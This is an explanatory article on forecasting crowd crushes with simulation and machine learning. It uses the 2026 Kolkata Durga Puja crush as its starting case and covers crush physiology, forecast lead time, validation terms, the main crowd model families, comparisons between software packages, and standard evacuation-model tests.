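# Can Crowd Simulation and Machine Learning Forecast Crowd Crushes Before an Event?

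## Crowd crushes and what it means to forecast one

A crowd crush is an incident in which compression or falling injures or kills people in a crowd too dense to move freely. On the night of 17 October 2026, a crush killed 19 people in Kolkata, India, during Durga Puja, an annual Hindu festival for which local clubs put up temporary pavilions, or pandals. It happened at the pandal in Chorbagan, in the north of the city. The state's chief minister, Suvendu Adhikari, first announced 17 deaths and then 19, with 25 people injured, according to The Straits Times' *19 dead, 25 hurt in stampede at India religious gathering* (2026). Police still put the death toll at 19 on 26 October.

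The crush began after sudden rain, but accounts differ on how the rain led to deaths. In the first version, according to ABC News' *Stampede at a popular Hindu festival in eastern India kills 19* (2026), a crowd near the pavilion ran for cover and some people fell on the road. A senior police officer told reporters that an announcement caused a commotion after the rain began, and that people waiting outside then pushed forward and fell. The fullest account came nine days later, in Prokerala's *Kolkata Durga Puja stampede* (2026). It describes people outside trying to get in and people inside not wanting to go out into the rain when an announcement said that the pavilion had collapsed and told everyone to leave. Police arrested two people on suspicion of making the announcement, but were still checking how far the evidence supported this explanation. The deaths occurred at a narrow, dimly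 lit exit, according to Hindustan Times' *2 Chor Bagan club members arrested over announcement that led to Kolkata* (2026), and earlier videos appeared to show large crowds waiting in lanes that let only a few people through at a time. Two inquiries are under way, and one of them questioned 16 police officers on 31 October, according to the Hindi daily Jagran's *बंगाल* (2026).

In September, the width of the lanes and the popularity of the festival were known, but nobody could have known when it would rain or how the announcement would be worded. Planners, police and organisers now use computer simulations of crowds, and increasingly machine learning, to judge beforehand whether an event could end like this one. Their judgements have to account for both kinds of fact.

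### How people die in a dense crowd

Most victims suffocate because steady pressure from front and back stops them from expanding their chests to breathe in. Doctors call this traumatic or compressive asphyxia. According to the case report *Traumatic asphyxia due to blunt chest trauma*, the French physician Ollivier described it in the nineteenth century from the bodies of people who had died in Paris crowds, and its signs include a blue, swollen face and pinpoint bleeding on the face, neck and upper chest. *A Crowd Disaster Study* (Chang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), an editorial on the 2022 crush in Seoul's Itaewon district, explains that victims often die standing up, held in place by their neighbours, and drop only when the pressure eases. Pressure from the sides seems less deadly because it spares the lungs and rib cage, and some Itaewon survivors believed that turning their bodies had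 saved them.

Chang and colleagues cite an estimate that a static load of about 2,550 newtons, the weight of 260 kilograms, is enough to break a section of an adult man's rib cage loose. Crowds have bent steel railings, which takes roughly 4,500 newtons. The people who died at Itaewon were disproportionately women and people of smaller build, so much smaller loads can probably kill. The danger also depends on how long the load lasts. A risk formula in *Modelling physical contacts to evaluate the individual risk in a dense crowd*, fitted to experiments, multiplies a term for the average load on a person by a term for its duration.

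People in a crush can also die after falling. Pushes travel through a packed crowd as waves, which open gaps that people stumble into, bringing others down on top of them. *How crowd accidents are reported in the news media* (Feliciani, Corbetta and colleagues, 2023) describes this sequence and adds that the details differ from one accident to the next. A person who falls in a dense crowd seldom gets up. News reports usually say that the crowd trampled such victims, but the American engineer John Fruin held that virtually all crowd deaths come from compressive asphyxia, and Sun and Badler (2018) repeat this view in *Exploring the Consequences of Crowd Compression Through Physics-Based Simulation*. The two descriptions are more compatible than they seem, since people at the bottom of a pile also die because they cannot breathe. Doctors perform few autopsies after such disasters and authorities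 often withhold the reports, so modellers usually have no data to check a predicted pattern of injuries against.

Both routes begin when people lose control over their own movement. Sieben and Seyfried interviewed 136 witnesses of the 2010 crush at the Love Parade music festival in Germany. The witnesses described falling and being carried sideways by waves in the crowd. People caught in this way cannot choose to stop or go back, and those at the rear, who still can, do not see what is happening at the front.

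Density, the number of people per square metre, is the usual measure of how near a crowd is to this state. At one or two people per square metre, walkers can mostly choose their own pace. At around four, people shuffle and touch their neighbours, though a standing audience can stay that dense for hours without harm. According to Fruin, a crowd starts to behave almost like a fluid at about seven. Feliciani and colleagues class densities above ten as high risk, and note that fatal accidents also happen at lower densities. These bands are rough, and the place of measurement also matters, because a square averaging three people per square metre can have nine at the barrier.

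### "Stampede" and "panic"

Nearly every report from Kolkata used the word "stampede", which many researchers avoid. Dictionaries define a stampede as a sudden rush, typically of frightened cattle, but people in a very dense crowd have no room to run. Feliciani and colleagues analysed 372 news reports of crowd accidents from 1900 to 2019 and found that "stampede" was more common than "panic", with a gradual move towards "crush" in recent years. Rogsch and colleagues had earlier studied 127 accidents and concluded that reporters often misused both "stampede" and "panic".

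The objection is about causes as much as manners, because "panic" suggests that people lost their heads and that fear spread from one to the next. Psychologists who study disasters have largely abandoned that view. Real panic is rare and does not spread by contagion, and survivors commonly describe people helping one another. This matters for forecasting because a model built from head counts, passage widths and walking speeds at least includes the relevant variables if crowding causes most crushes, but would leave out the main cause if contagious panic did.

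Kolkata does not fit neatly into either category. In some accounts people ran for cover, which meets the dictionary definition of a rush, and investigators readily use the word "panic". But running from rain does not normally kill people, and here they seem to have run into a packed lane and a narrow exit. Changing the vocabulary may also achieve less than its advocates hope. In a survey by Lügering and colleagues, members of the public had the same picture of selfish, rushing crowds whether the researchers wrote "mass panic", "mass accident" or "mass disaster".

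### What there is to forecast

A forecast about a crowd can concern several quantities. The easiest to forecast is attendance, meaning how many people will come and when, but it is also the least directly related to deaths. Attendance forecasts are also the easiest to check, at least where somebody counts the people who come.

Flow is the number of people who pass a line per unit of time, and capacity is the largest flow that a passage can carry. Suppose a festival has one gate that can pass 24,000 people an hour, and 30,000 an hour arrive. The crowd in front of the gate then grows by 6,000 people an hour. If the space there measures 2,000 square metres, the average density reaches three people per square metre after one hour and six after two. If arrivals are ten per cent lower, at 27,000 an hour, the crowd grows by only 3,000 an hour, and the density after two hours is three, which is uncomfortable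 but no worse. A ten per cent error in the attendance forecast therefore changes the density by a factor of two. When arrivals are near capacity, a mediocre attendance estimate can make the density forecast badly wrong even if the model of how people walk is very good.

Peak density is harder still to forecast, because the forecast needs a place and a time as well as a total. The average in the example doesn't show how dense the crowd gets right at the gate. The probability that people will be hurt is the hardest to forecast, and it is what a licensing officer would most like to know. It depends not only on density but also on how long the pressure lasts, who is standing where, and whether someone falls. Deaths are also rare across events, so there are few cases from which to estimate the odds.

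### Lead time

Lead time is the time between a warning and the danger it warns of. Months ahead, organisers can move an event, widen an exit or limit tickets, but they know little beyond the site plan and the turnout of past years. A few days ahead, they have ticket sales, travel bookings and a usable weather forecast, and can still change staffing and barriers. Hours before the peak, trains and cameras provide real counts, and police can close a station or divert arrivals. A warning of minutes leaves time to stop people entering, but a warning of seconds is almost useless in a dense crowd because people have nowhere to go.

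The matters before the Kolkata inquiry span this whole scale. *Bengal Forms SIT to Probe Chorbagan Stampede, Seeks Report in 3 Months* (Chowdhuri, 2026) lists overcrowding, the weather, gate management, rumours, electrical failure, and the entrances and exits. Anyone could have inspected the exits weeks before. Rain can be forecast days or hours ahead, and a crowd is visible as it builds. A rumour or a false announcement gives no lead time, although a planner could have asked in advance what would happen if everyone near an exit suddenly wanted to use it.

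In the research literature, "prediction" often refers to short time spans. A standard benchmark for machine-learning models of pedestrians gives a model 3.2 seconds of each person's track and scores its prediction of the next 4.8 seconds. Chang and colleagues hope for "crowd behavior prediction programs" that work with cameras and sensors, which would give warnings on the day, based on a crowd that has already formed. Sun and Badler write of attempts to predict the pressure in a crowd when crushing occurs, which is a calculation of force with no lead time. All of this can be useful, and minutes can save lives. But a model that starts from the positions of people already in the street is given most of what a planner would need to guess three months earlier, so its success is weak evidence that it could forecast a crush that far ahead.

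A long lead time also helps only if somebody acts on the warning. At Itaewon, people called the authorities for help hours before the crush, but the calls went unheeded.

### Forecasts and scenarios

A scenario calculation gives a result that holds only if the assumed arrivals, routes and behaviour occur, such as "If 30,000 people an hour arrive and all of them use the north gate, density there will reach six people per square metre by nine o'clock." A pre-event forecast predicts what will happen at the event itself, using only what is known before people arrive. An example is "There is a one in five chance that density at the north gate will pass six people per square metre on Saturday."

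Most simulation results in an event plan describe what would happen if certain assumptions held, such as a given crowd size. That is often useful, because a planner who compares two gate layouts under the same assumed crowd may learn which is safer without knowing how many people will come. The results become misleading when readers treat them as forecasts of the event itself. If twice the expected crowd comes and the event goes badly, the scenario hasn't been proved wrong, and if half the expected crowd comes and the event passes safely, it hasn't been confirmed, because the assumed crowd never came. *When Crowds Turn Deadly* (Outlook India, 2026) notes that the 2014 guide for crowd managers from India's disaster authority lists attendance above the estimate among dangerous conditions. A single scenario based on the estimate leaves out that danger.

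### How to tell whether a model works

Several words for testing a model sound alike and support very different claims. The examples in the table are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking that software computes what its equations say | A simulated walker with a speed of 1.3 metres per second crosses 13 metres of empty corridor in ten seconds |
| Calibration | Adjusting a model's parameters until its output matches known data | A modeller alters walking speeds until the simulated gate passes the 400 people a minute that stewards counted last year |
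| Validation | Checking that a model's output matches the real world for a stated use | For the decision when to close a gate, simulated queues match the queues on video |
| Retrospective fit | Agreement with an event whose outcome was known when the model was set up | A simulation written after an inquiry puts the highest density where the victims died |
| Out-of-sample test | A test on events or places that played no part in building or calibrating the model | A team tunes a model on one city's festival, then tries it on another city's |
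| Blind prediction | A prediction fixed before the modeller learns the result | On Friday a modeller lodges Saturday's expected peak density with a third party |
| Recall | The share of real dangers that the model flagged | Four gates became dangerous and the model had flagged three of them: 75 per cent |
| Precision | The share of flags that were real dangers | The model flagged 30 gates and three became dangerous: 10 per cent |

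A retrospective fit is the easiest of these results to get and to overrate. Whoever builds a model after a disaster knows where and when people died, and can adjust uncertain inputs, such as the arrival rate, until the simulated crowd packs together at that spot. Several different settings may do this equally well. The fit also doesn't show whether the same model would have produced a crush at some of the festivals that ended safely.

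Recall and precision together account for those safe events. Kolkata had around 3,500 pandals in October 2026. If a model had flagged 35 of them (one per cent) in September, including Chorbagan, and Chorbagan was the only one in real danger, the model's recall would have been perfect and its precision just under three per cent. Whether that counts as a good forecast depends on how the city responds to a flag. Sending extra stewards to 35 sites is cheap, but few cities would accept cancelling 35 festivals to prevent one crush.

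### Four earlier disasters

Much of the evidence about crowd models comes from four disasters. On 12 January 2006, a crush at the Jamarat Bridge in Mina, near Mecca, killed at least 346 people during the Hajj, the annual Muslim pilgrimage. On 24 September 2015, another crush in Mina killed 769 pilgrims by Saudi Arabia's official count, and more than 2,400 by an Associated Press tally of deaths reported by other countries. At the Love Parade in Duisburg, Germany, on 24 July 2010, 21 people died and more than 500 were injured on and around a ramp that served as both entrance and exit. In Itaewon, where more than 100,000 people had gathered for Halloween on 29 October 2022, a crush in a narrow alley killed at least 159 people, according to Chang and colleagues. Some counts give 158 because they exclude a survivor who died by suicide that December.

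## How crowd simulations turn an event plan into a prediction

A crowd simulation calculates where people will be at each moment of an event, starting from a drawing of the site and assumptions about the people. Some simulations take only a page of arithmetic, while others update every simulated visitor's position several times a second. They all need similar inputs, and a mistake in an early input affects everything calculated from it.

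### From site plan to risk map

The modeller starts by drawing the walls, fences, gates and stairs and marking where people can walk. Mistakes in this drawing can make the simulation predict a danger that does not exist. IFSEC Global, a security industry trade website, criticises a report on a major event in which a simulation predicted more than six people per square metre at a pinch point on the way out. Free online maps show that the real road is ten metres wide with a level field beside it. A crowd that can spill onto the field is unlikely to pack as tightly as one between walls.

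The next input is the arrival curve, the number of people who arrive at each entrance each minute. Total attendance is not enough. If 20,000 people arrive evenly over four hours, about 83 reach the gates each minute, but if they all arrive within 50 minutes, 400 do. Planners estimate the curve from ticket sales, train timetables and counts at past events, or simply assume one.

The simulated people then need routes. Modellers often separate three decisions: where people go and when, which way they take, and how they step around each other. A program may send everyone along the shortest path, the quickest path given the queues, or a path the modeller dictates. Signs, loudspeaker announcements and social media also change where people go. The planning guide *Developing a safe, robust crowd management plan* treats such information as one of three influences on a crowd, alongside site design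 and management, and has planners assess all three separately for arrival, movement around the site and departure. Stairs that are adequate for a crowd arriving over three hours can be dangerous when everyone leaves at once.

The next step is to set the walking rules, which determine how fast people move, how much room they take up and how they react to neighbours. The families of models described below differ mainly in these rules.

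The program can then calculate everyone's position, or at least the number of people in each part of the site, minute by minute. It produces a map with red patches wherever the simulated density exceeds a chosen threshold. In the United Kingdom that threshold is often four people per square metre, the limit in the Green Guide, the official guide to safety at sports grounds. IFSEC Global puts the limit for a crush at about six. The map usually doesn't show how long the pressure lasts or whether anyone falls. Crowd pressure, the density multiplied by the variance of walking velocity, is an alternative warning measure, but it requires a model that simulates jostling accurately as well as the number of people.

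### Hand calculation and the queue

The simplest models need only widths, areas and rates. For the road with the supposed pinch point, IFSEC Global assumes that 82 people a minute can pass for each metre of width, so the ten-metre-wide road can carry 820 a minute. The stretch is 160 metres long, and its 1,600 square metres hold 6,400 people at the Green Guide's limit of four per square metre. If people arrive faster than 820 a minute, a queue grows, and a spreadsheet can track its size minute by minute.

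The rule for a queue in front of a passage is:

density after *t* minutes = starting density + (arrivals per minute − capacity) × *t* ÷ area

In an invented example, a passage carries 320 people a minute while 400 a minute arrive. The waiting area in front of it measures 600 square metres and starts with 600 people, or one per square metre. The crowd there grows by 80 people a minute, so after 30 minutes it reaches 3,000, or five per square metre. The table shows what happens if only the arrival forecast is wrong.

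| Arrivals per minute | Surplus per minute | Time to reach five people per m² |
|---|---|---|
| 440 (10% more than forecast) | 120 | 20 minutes |
| 400 (as forecast) | 80 | 30 minutes |
| 360 (10% fewer) | 40 | 60 minutes |
| 320 (20% fewer) | 0 | No queue forms |

As at the festival gate described earlier, a small percentage error in the arrivals causes a much larger one in the queue. For small errors, the percentage error is multiplied by the ratio of arrivals to surplus, which here is 400 to 80, or five.

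The way people walk affects this calculation only through the passage's capacity of 320 people a minute. Two programs may model shuffling, overtaking and squeezing past differently, but if both let 320 people a minute through, both predict that the area will reach five people per square metre in 30 minutes. The arrival forecast can therefore matter more than the walking model, but the capacity still has to be right. If the passage carries 10 per cent less than planned, the area reaches that density in about 21 minutes, and if it carries 10 per cent more, in 50.

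The calculation leaves out much that matters in a packed crowd. It spreads people evenly over the 600 square metres, although they press towards the front. It also keeps the outflow constant, but fewer people may get through a passage once the crowd in front of it is tight. If the outflow dropped to 280 people a minute when the density reached three people per square metre, the 30 minutes would shorten to 25. The calculation also doesn't include pushing or the risk of a fall.

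*Developing a safe, robust crowd management plan* reviews major incidents of the previous 27 years, identifies those caused by faulty site design, and concludes that work on flow rates, fill times and capacity would probably have helped most. The judgement is plausible, but it comes from somebody who teaches these methods and rests on a reading of past accidents rather than a test.

### The social force model

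In the social force model, every simulated person is a disc that moves as if forces were pushing it. Dirk Helbing and Péter Molnár introduced the model in the 1990s. The version that deals with crushes comes from Helbing, Farkas and Vicsek, in *Simulating Dynamical Features of Escape Panic*. For each person,

mass × acceleration = driving term + forces from other people + forces from walls

The driving term is *m*(*v*₀ − *v*)/*τ*, where *m* is the person's mass, *v*₀ the velocity they want, *v* their actual velocity and *τ* the time they take to adjust. Helbing and colleagues set *τ* at half a second, so an 80-kilogram person who is standing still and wants to walk at one metre per second pushes forward with 160 newtons.

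The force between two people has three parts. If *d* is the distance between their centres and *r* is the sum of their radii, they touch when *d* equals *r*.

- **Repulsion**, *A* exp((*r* − *d*)/*B*), pushes people apart before they touch and stands for the wish to keep one's distance. With *A* = 2,000 newtons and *B* = 8 centimetres, it is about 4 newtons at a gap of half a metre and 164 newtons at 20 centimetres, roughly enough to stop the walker above.
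- **Body contact**, *k*(*r* − *d*), applies only when people touch and resists compression. With *k* = 120,000 newtons per metre, an overlap of one centimetre gives 1,200 newtons.
- **Sliding friction**, *κ*(*r* − *d*)Δ*v*, also applies only on contact. It acts sideways and slows people who rub past each other, in proportion to the overlap and to their difference in speed, Δ*v*.

Walls act on people in the same way. A program adds up the forces on each person, moves everyone a tiny distance and repeats.

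Helbing and colleagues simulated 200 people leaving a room 15 metres square through a door one metre wide. The room emptied faster as people's desired walking speed rose to about 1.5 metres per second. Above that speed, people jammed in arches around the door that broke in bursts, and the whole group took longer to leave. At desired speeds above about five metres per second, some people were injured. The model counts a person as injured when the summed force on them passes 1,600 newtons per metre of body circumference, which is about 3,000 newtons in all for someone 60 centimetres across.

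A planner should be cautious with such figures. The researchers fitted *A* and *B* to measured flows through doors in ordinary conditions, and reported that they found no suitable data on escape panics to test the model quantitatively. They also report that its main effects persist under reasonable changes in the parameters. In *Exploring Dense Crowd Dynamics*, a review, Chatagnon, Tordeux and Chraibi (2025) warn that small changes in the coefficients of such models can significantly change the outcome. Both can be true, because arches may form at the door under many settings while the number of people who get out per minute, which a density forecast needs, changes a lot.

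Another problem is that these simulations add people's wish to keep their distance to physical pushes, with both measured in newtons. When two people first touch, the repulsion term is already 2,000 newtons, although neither body has compressed the other. Anyone reading a contact force from such a simulation has to know which terms it includes.

Representing people as discs stops working at very high density. Helbing and colleagues gave people diameters between 50 and 70 centimetres. Discs 60 centimetres across, packed as tightly as possible, reach only 3.2 people per square metre before they overlap. At seven people per square metre, the density at which a crowd starts to behave like a fluid, neighbouring discs would have to overlap by 19 centimetres, producing a force of more than 20,000 newtons at each contact. The simulated people also never lose their balance and cannot turn sideways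 to take up less room.

Velocity-based models are similar and are common in commercial software. Each simulated person rules out every velocity that would lead to a collision and takes the remaining one closest to their desired velocity. According to Chatagnon, Tordeux and Chraibi, this works well at low and moderate density. In a packed crowd, contact is unavoidable, so a rule for avoiding it describes little of how people move.

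### Cellular automata

A cellular automaton divides the floor into squares, each holding at most one person, and time moves in steps. *Friction effects and clogging in a cellular automaton model for pedestrian dynamics*, by Kirchner, Nishinari and Schadschneider, gives the rules for a widely used type. Each square has two numbers: *S*, which increases towards the exit, and *D*, a trace that people leave as they walk and that spreads and fades. Each step covers about 0.3 seconds and runs as follows.

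1. The program updates the trace *D*.
2. For every person it works out the probability of moving to each free neighbouring cell, *p* = *N* exp(*aS* + *bD*). Here *a* is the strength of the pull towards the exit, *b* the tendency to follow others, and *N* a factor that makes the probabilities add up to one. Occupied cells and walls get zero.
3. Each person picks a cell at random according to these probabilities.
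4. If two or more people pick the same cell, then with probability *μ* nobody moves. Otherwise one of them gets the cell and the rest stay put.
5. Everyone who can move does so at the same time, and *D* rises by one in each cell that somebody has left.

With *a* = 3, a person is about 20 times as likely to choose a cell one unit closer to the exit as the one next to it. The friction parameter *μ* represents the hesitation and blocking when people compete for the same space, and it can dominate the result. At a jammed door one cell wide, someone has to win the last free cell and then step out. With *μ* = 0 this takes two steps, so about 100 people leave a minute. With *μ* = 0.9 it takes 11 steps on average, and about 18 leave a minute. Kirchner and colleagues also found that at high friction a stronger pull towards the exit can lengthen the evacuation, much as in the social force model. Results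 also vary more between runs as friction increases, and they warn that an average evacuation time is then not always meaningful for judging safety.

A grid model limits crowd density because each cell holds at most one person. According to *Discretisation effects and the influence of walking speed in cellular automata models*, the usual cell is 40 centimetres square, which allows at most 6.25 people per square metre. Some programs use 50-centimetre cells, which allow at most four. With these larger cells, the waiting area in the worked example can never reach five people per square metre, however many people arrive, so a risk map with its threshold at five will never turn red. Instead, the jam spreads backwards over more floor. The model also gives no contact force, because cells do not compress, and it represents friction only as a probability of standing still.

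### Continuum models

Very large crowds are expensive to simulate one person at a time. Continuum models describe the crowd as a fluid with a density and a speed at every point, so the cost of the computation no longer depends on the number of people. Their basis is that people do not appear or vanish. For a crowd moving along a corridor,

∂*ρ*/∂*t* + ∂*F*/∂*x* = 0

where *ρ* is the density and *F* the flow per metre of width. The equation means that the density at a spot rises when more people flow in than out. It has two unknowns, so the modeller must add a relation between them, the fundamental diagram. As density increases, flow first rises to the capacity and then falls as people get in each other's way. Appert-Rolland and Barbaro (2025), in *Macroscopic pedestrian dynamics modelling*, explain how these two pieces together give the movement of a queue. Where a freely walking crowd meets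 a congested one, the boundary travels at the speed

*s* = (*F*₁ − *F*₂)/(*ρ*₁ − *ρ*₂)

Suppose people approach at a density of one per square metre and a flow of 1.2 people per metre per second, and the queue ahead has a density of four per square metre and a flow of 0.8. Then *s* is −0.4/3, or about −0.13 metres per second, so the tail of the queue moves backwards by eight metres a minute. A planner can use this speed to estimate when the queue will reach a road junction or the foot of a station staircase. The simple queue rule cannot give that estimate because it does not include position.

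On an open square, the model must also specify which way people walk. In a model that Roger Hughes published in 2002, everyone takes the direction with the shortest remaining travel time, including delays from congestion. In some newer versions, known as mean field games, people also anticipate congestion that has not formed yet.

The fundamental diagram is the weak point at high density. Appert-Rolland and Barbaro note that no universal diagram can be obtained for pedestrians, because the relation depends on the situation. The congested end of the curve is the hardest to determine because people in contact still squeeze forward, whereas cars in a jam stop completely. Chatagnon, Tordeux and Chraibi argue that the concept no longer applies once bodies lock together. More elaborate continuum models add a pressure term that grows steeply with density to keep the simulated crowd from overfilling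 the space. That term does not give the load on any one person's chest, and the models cannot represent a person falling because they treat the crowd as a fluid.

### Newer models for very dense crowds

Several groups have tried to fill these gaps, each starting with a different one. *LEMONS* (Dufour, Stapelle and Nicolas, 2025) starts with body shape. Discs as wide as real shoulders, placed at random, reached only about four people per square metre, while observers of real crowds have sometimes measured more than eight. Smaller discs would raise the density but pass through corridors too easily. *LEMONS* therefore builds each person from five overlapping discs, fitted to a cross-section of the chest and scaled with body measurements of about 6,000 US Army personnel. These shapes pack to 7.2 per square metre. On contact they behave like damped springs, start to slide when the sideways force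 is large enough, and can rotate.

LEMONS doesn't model what people want to do, so the user has to supply the force that moves each person forward. Its simulated bodies are based on those of soldiers, with men over-represented, while the dead at Itaewon were disproportionately women and people of smaller build.

*When legs and bodies synchronize* (Chatagnon, Chraibi and colleagues, 2026) models how people in a crowd keep their balance. Each simulated person has two positions, one for the upper body and one for the legs. When the upper body moves away from above the feet, it tends to fall further in that direction, and the legs move to get back under it. Bodies push against bodies and legs against legs. The simulated crowd produces waves without any outside trigger when the legs recover quickly and people move fast. When balance fails faster than the legs recover and movement is slow, everyone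 circles together, about once every 12 seconds. Researchers have seen waves at an Oasis concert in 2005 and circling at the San Fermín festival in Pamplona, and the earlier contact models did not produce either.

This makes it more credible that balance drives such motion, but the model is still far from ready for planning events. The simulated crowd stood in a square whose opposite edges join up, with no walls, gates or exits, and the researchers chose one group of settings that produces waves and another that produces circling. Before using the model for a festival, planners would have to find out which settings describe the people who will come.

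Other hybrids combine existing types of model. *Simulation and prediction of dense crowd dynamics* (Dang, 2025) lets simulated people switch between a coarser and a more detailed model as the density around them changes. Dang calibrated it with counts of people leaving the Festival of Lights in Lyon, and it followed the general trend of the outflow. But the highest density in that data was 2.6 people per square metre, well below the range in which crushes usually happen. *Learning Extremely High Density Crowds as Active Matters* (He, Yue and colleagues, 2025) targets densities of five people per square metre and above. It treats the crowd as a material that stretches easily but resists compression more strongly the more it is compressed, places individuals in it as particles, and uses neural networks to learn its stiffness from video. Each prediction starts from the motion in a single video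 frame, so it can begin only once the crowd is there.

### The same building in different software

Two studies of one office building in Paris show how much the choice of software, and of the person using it, can change the result. In November 2019, about 1,350 people left the ten-storey building in an announced drill that took around seven minutes. Jullien, Dréan and colleagues (2020), in *Evacuation modelling*, then simulated the drill with several programs. Among them, FDS+EVAC uses social forces and buildingEXODUS uses a grid. In Pathfinder, people steer around each other and look for the quickest way out. Cromosim has two versions. One models people as rigid discs that cannot overlap, and the other treats rooms as compartments that empty through doors of fixed capacity, a kind of hand calculation on a network.

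The teams gave every program the same number of people per floor and the same walking speeds, based on observations of the drill. They did not otherwise tune the programs to match the outcome. The total times still ranged from about 450 to 760 seconds. Jullien and colleagues place the drill inside that range, although they recorded seven minutes (420 seconds) for leaving the building, which is below it. The table gives the time in seconds at which the last person reached the bottom of each main staircase. The simulated times exclude the roughly 50 seconds that people took on average before they set off.

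| Staircase | Pathfinder, user 1 | Pathfinder, user 2 | FDS+EVAC | buildingEXODUS | Cromosim, discs | Cromosim, compartments | Drill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 483 | 405 | 680 | 413 | 343 | 283 | 385 |
| B | 614 | 630 | 560 | 459 | 311 | 389 | 335 |
| C | 379 | 304 | 440 | 315 | 298 | 249 | 340 |
| D | 442 | 418 | 560 | 410 | 353 | 265 | 355 |

On staircase B, the slowest result is twice the fastest. On staircase C, the two Pathfinder users' results differ by a quarter, even though they had the same instructions. Jullien and colleagues suggest that the users may have drawn the stairs and exits differently or placed people differently at the start. They think most of the gap between programs comes from how each one handles clogging at narrow points, especially where people from a landing join those already on the stairs. In FDS+EVAC, for instance, everyone took the shortest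 line and kept to the inner wall, which wasted part of the stairs.

The number of people waiting in one place indicates crush risk better than evacuation time does. In the area by the main entrance doors, the programs predicted steady crowds of 10, 20 and 50 people, so the highest predicted density was five times the lowest.

A hand calculation under French fire rules gave an evacuation time of 177 seconds, or about three minutes, but the real evacuation took seven. The calculation allowed for queues at the door of each floor but not for people merging on the stairs. A planner who relied on it would have dangerously underestimated the time people needed to get out.

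Jullien, Dréan and colleagues followed up in *Evacuation modelling* (2022) by testing which inputs matter most. They varied walking speed from 0.6 to 1.4 metres per second and body width from 40 to 60 centimetres. Speed accounted for around 80 per cent of the variation in evacuation time and body width for 14 to 22 per cent. Those shares hold only for this building and these ranges, and the range for speed was proportionally much wider. The effect of body width also differed between programs. Making people 20 per cent wider than the standard 50 centimetres lengthened the evacuation by about 25 per cent in Pathfinder and 40 per cent in FDS+EVAC, but by 3 per cent in Cromosim's compartment model, where the team had to mimic width by lowering door capacities. The programs with random elements needed about ten runs for each setting before their average settled.

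Neither study had to forecast arrivals, because everyone was already in the building and the researchers knew how many people there were. For that kind of problem, *Calibrating parameters of crowd evacuation simulation at strategic, tactical and operational levels* (2021) concludes that getting the flow through bottlenecks right matters most. The Paris programs also differed on this flow. Pathfinder and buildingEXODUS used a maximum of 1.33 people per second for each metre of door width, the compartment model 1.66 and the French rules 0.92.

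Those figures are for office doors, but they show how much a planner's choice of flow rate could change the forecast for the invented queue. At 1.33, a passage four metres wide carries about 320 people a minute, and the waiting area reaches five people per square metre in the 30 minutes calculated earlier. At 0.92 it carries 221, and the waiting area reaches that density in about 13 minutes. At 1.66 it carries 398 of the 400 who arrive each minute, and reaching the same density would take more than a day. An organiser with access to the real passage can narrow the range before the event by counting how many people get through it at a busy time.

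## Laboratory experiments and standard software tests

Developers usually put a crowd simulator through standard tests before consultants use it. Most of these tests come from shipping and fire safety, where the main question is how long people take to get out. The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, describes twelve of them in its *Revised guidelines on evacuation analysis for new and existing passenger ships* (2016). RiMEA, a German guideline, adapts these tests and adds others. German-speaking authorities use RiMEA to check evacuation reports on complex buildings, according to Rogsch, Klüpfel and colleagues (2014), who sit on its executive committee.

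In *The Process of Verification and Validation of Building Fire Evacuation Models* (2013), Ronchi, Kuligowski and colleagues proposed a procedure for testing these models for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), partly because developers were applying the ship tests to buildings. ISO then published an international standard, ISO 20414, *Fire safety engineering* (2020), and confirmed it in June 2026.

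### What the tests check

Four typical tests, from the ship guidelines and RiMEA, look like this.

| Test | Set-up | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Ship test 1 | One person walks along a 40-metre corridor at 1 metre per second | The walk takes 40 seconds |
| Ship test 4 | 100 people leave a room through an exit one metre wide | No more than 1.33 people per second get out |
| RiMEA test 9 | 1,000 people leave a room through four exits, then again with two of them closed | The first evacuation takes 40 to 60 per cent as long as the second |
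| RiMEA test 4 | People walk round a ring while their number rises | The flow at each density follows a published curve |

The corridor walk checks only the code, because its answer can be worked out by arithmetic. The exit test sets an upper limit of 1.33 people per second, which is in line with published flows through doors, but it sets no lower limit, so a simulator that lets out 0.92 people per second also passes. In the invented queue described earlier, the waiting area becomes dangerously full about 17 minutes sooner at 0.92 than at 1.33. Too low a flow errs on the safe side in a fire calculation, but it may not at a festival, because a gate that is too slow in the model keeps simulated people away from the next narrow point.

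Closing half the exits in a simulation tests whether the model reacts sensibly, but it doesn't show whether a real evacuation would take five minutes or fifteen. Ronchi and colleagues call such tests verification of emergent behaviour. They avoid the word "validation" because the tests compare results with current theories of behaviour, not directly with measurements.

The ring test does involve measurements, at one remove. Its reference curve comes from the Swiss engineer Ulrich Weidmann, who published it in the early 1990s:

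flow = 1.34 × *ρ* × (1 − exp(−1.913 × (1/*ρ* − 1/5.4)))

Here *ρ* is the density, 1.34 metres per second is the speed of an unhindered walker, and 5.4 people per square metre is the density at which everybody stands still. The flow peaks at about 1.2 people per metre per second, near a density of 1.8 people per square metre. In a simulator that follows the curve exactly, the crowd therefore stops moving at 5.4 people per square metre, but a real crowd at 7 people per square metre can surge like a fluid.

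Zhou, Klein and Mayer (2015), in *Guideline for Crowd Evacuation Simulation*, ran a simulator from their employer, Siemens, on all 14 tests in an older version of the RiMEA guideline, and it passed. They also repeated the tests with the floor plan turned or shifted and with different grid sizes, which is more than the guideline requires. In a test with a near and a far exit, at least 20 per cent of people must choose the far one. The simulator's share ranged from 22.6 to 42.4 per cent across the repetitions. All of these are passes, but nearly twice as many people at a gate could matter greatly at an event.

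The ship guidelines do not require comparison with a measured evacuation. IMO wrote in 2016 that there was too little reliable experimental data for a thorough comparison, and accepted the other checks as sufficient until better data became available. By then, the European project SAFEGUARD had run trials at sea, and a paper submitted to IMO (2012) had proposed two of its data sets, with acceptance criteria, for the guidelines. Little data had existed before the project, according to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*, and the first version of the guidelines used an arbitrary random distribution for the time passengers take to react.

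ISO 20414 goes further, with 21 verification tests and nine validation tests in the draft circulated in 2020. The validation tests cover delays before people set off, walking speed at different densities, stairwells, flights of steps, corners, opposing streams of people, choice of exit, openings, and walking in poor visibility. None of the nine covers pushing, contact force or falling. The published standard does not set one required level of accuracy for all uses, and ISO warns that accuracy depends heavily on the user's competence, as the two Pathfinder users in Paris illustrated.

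Developers generally run the tests themselves. Arup reports its tests of MassMotion in *Verification Testing of MassMotion 11.8 for IMO Circ 1533 / NIST TN 1822* (2024), and Thunderhead Engineering reports its tests of Pathfinder in *Pathfinder Verification and Validation* (2024). This arrangement is reasonable for checks on code, which anyone with a licence can repeat, but weaker when someone has to judge how closely the results should match the data.

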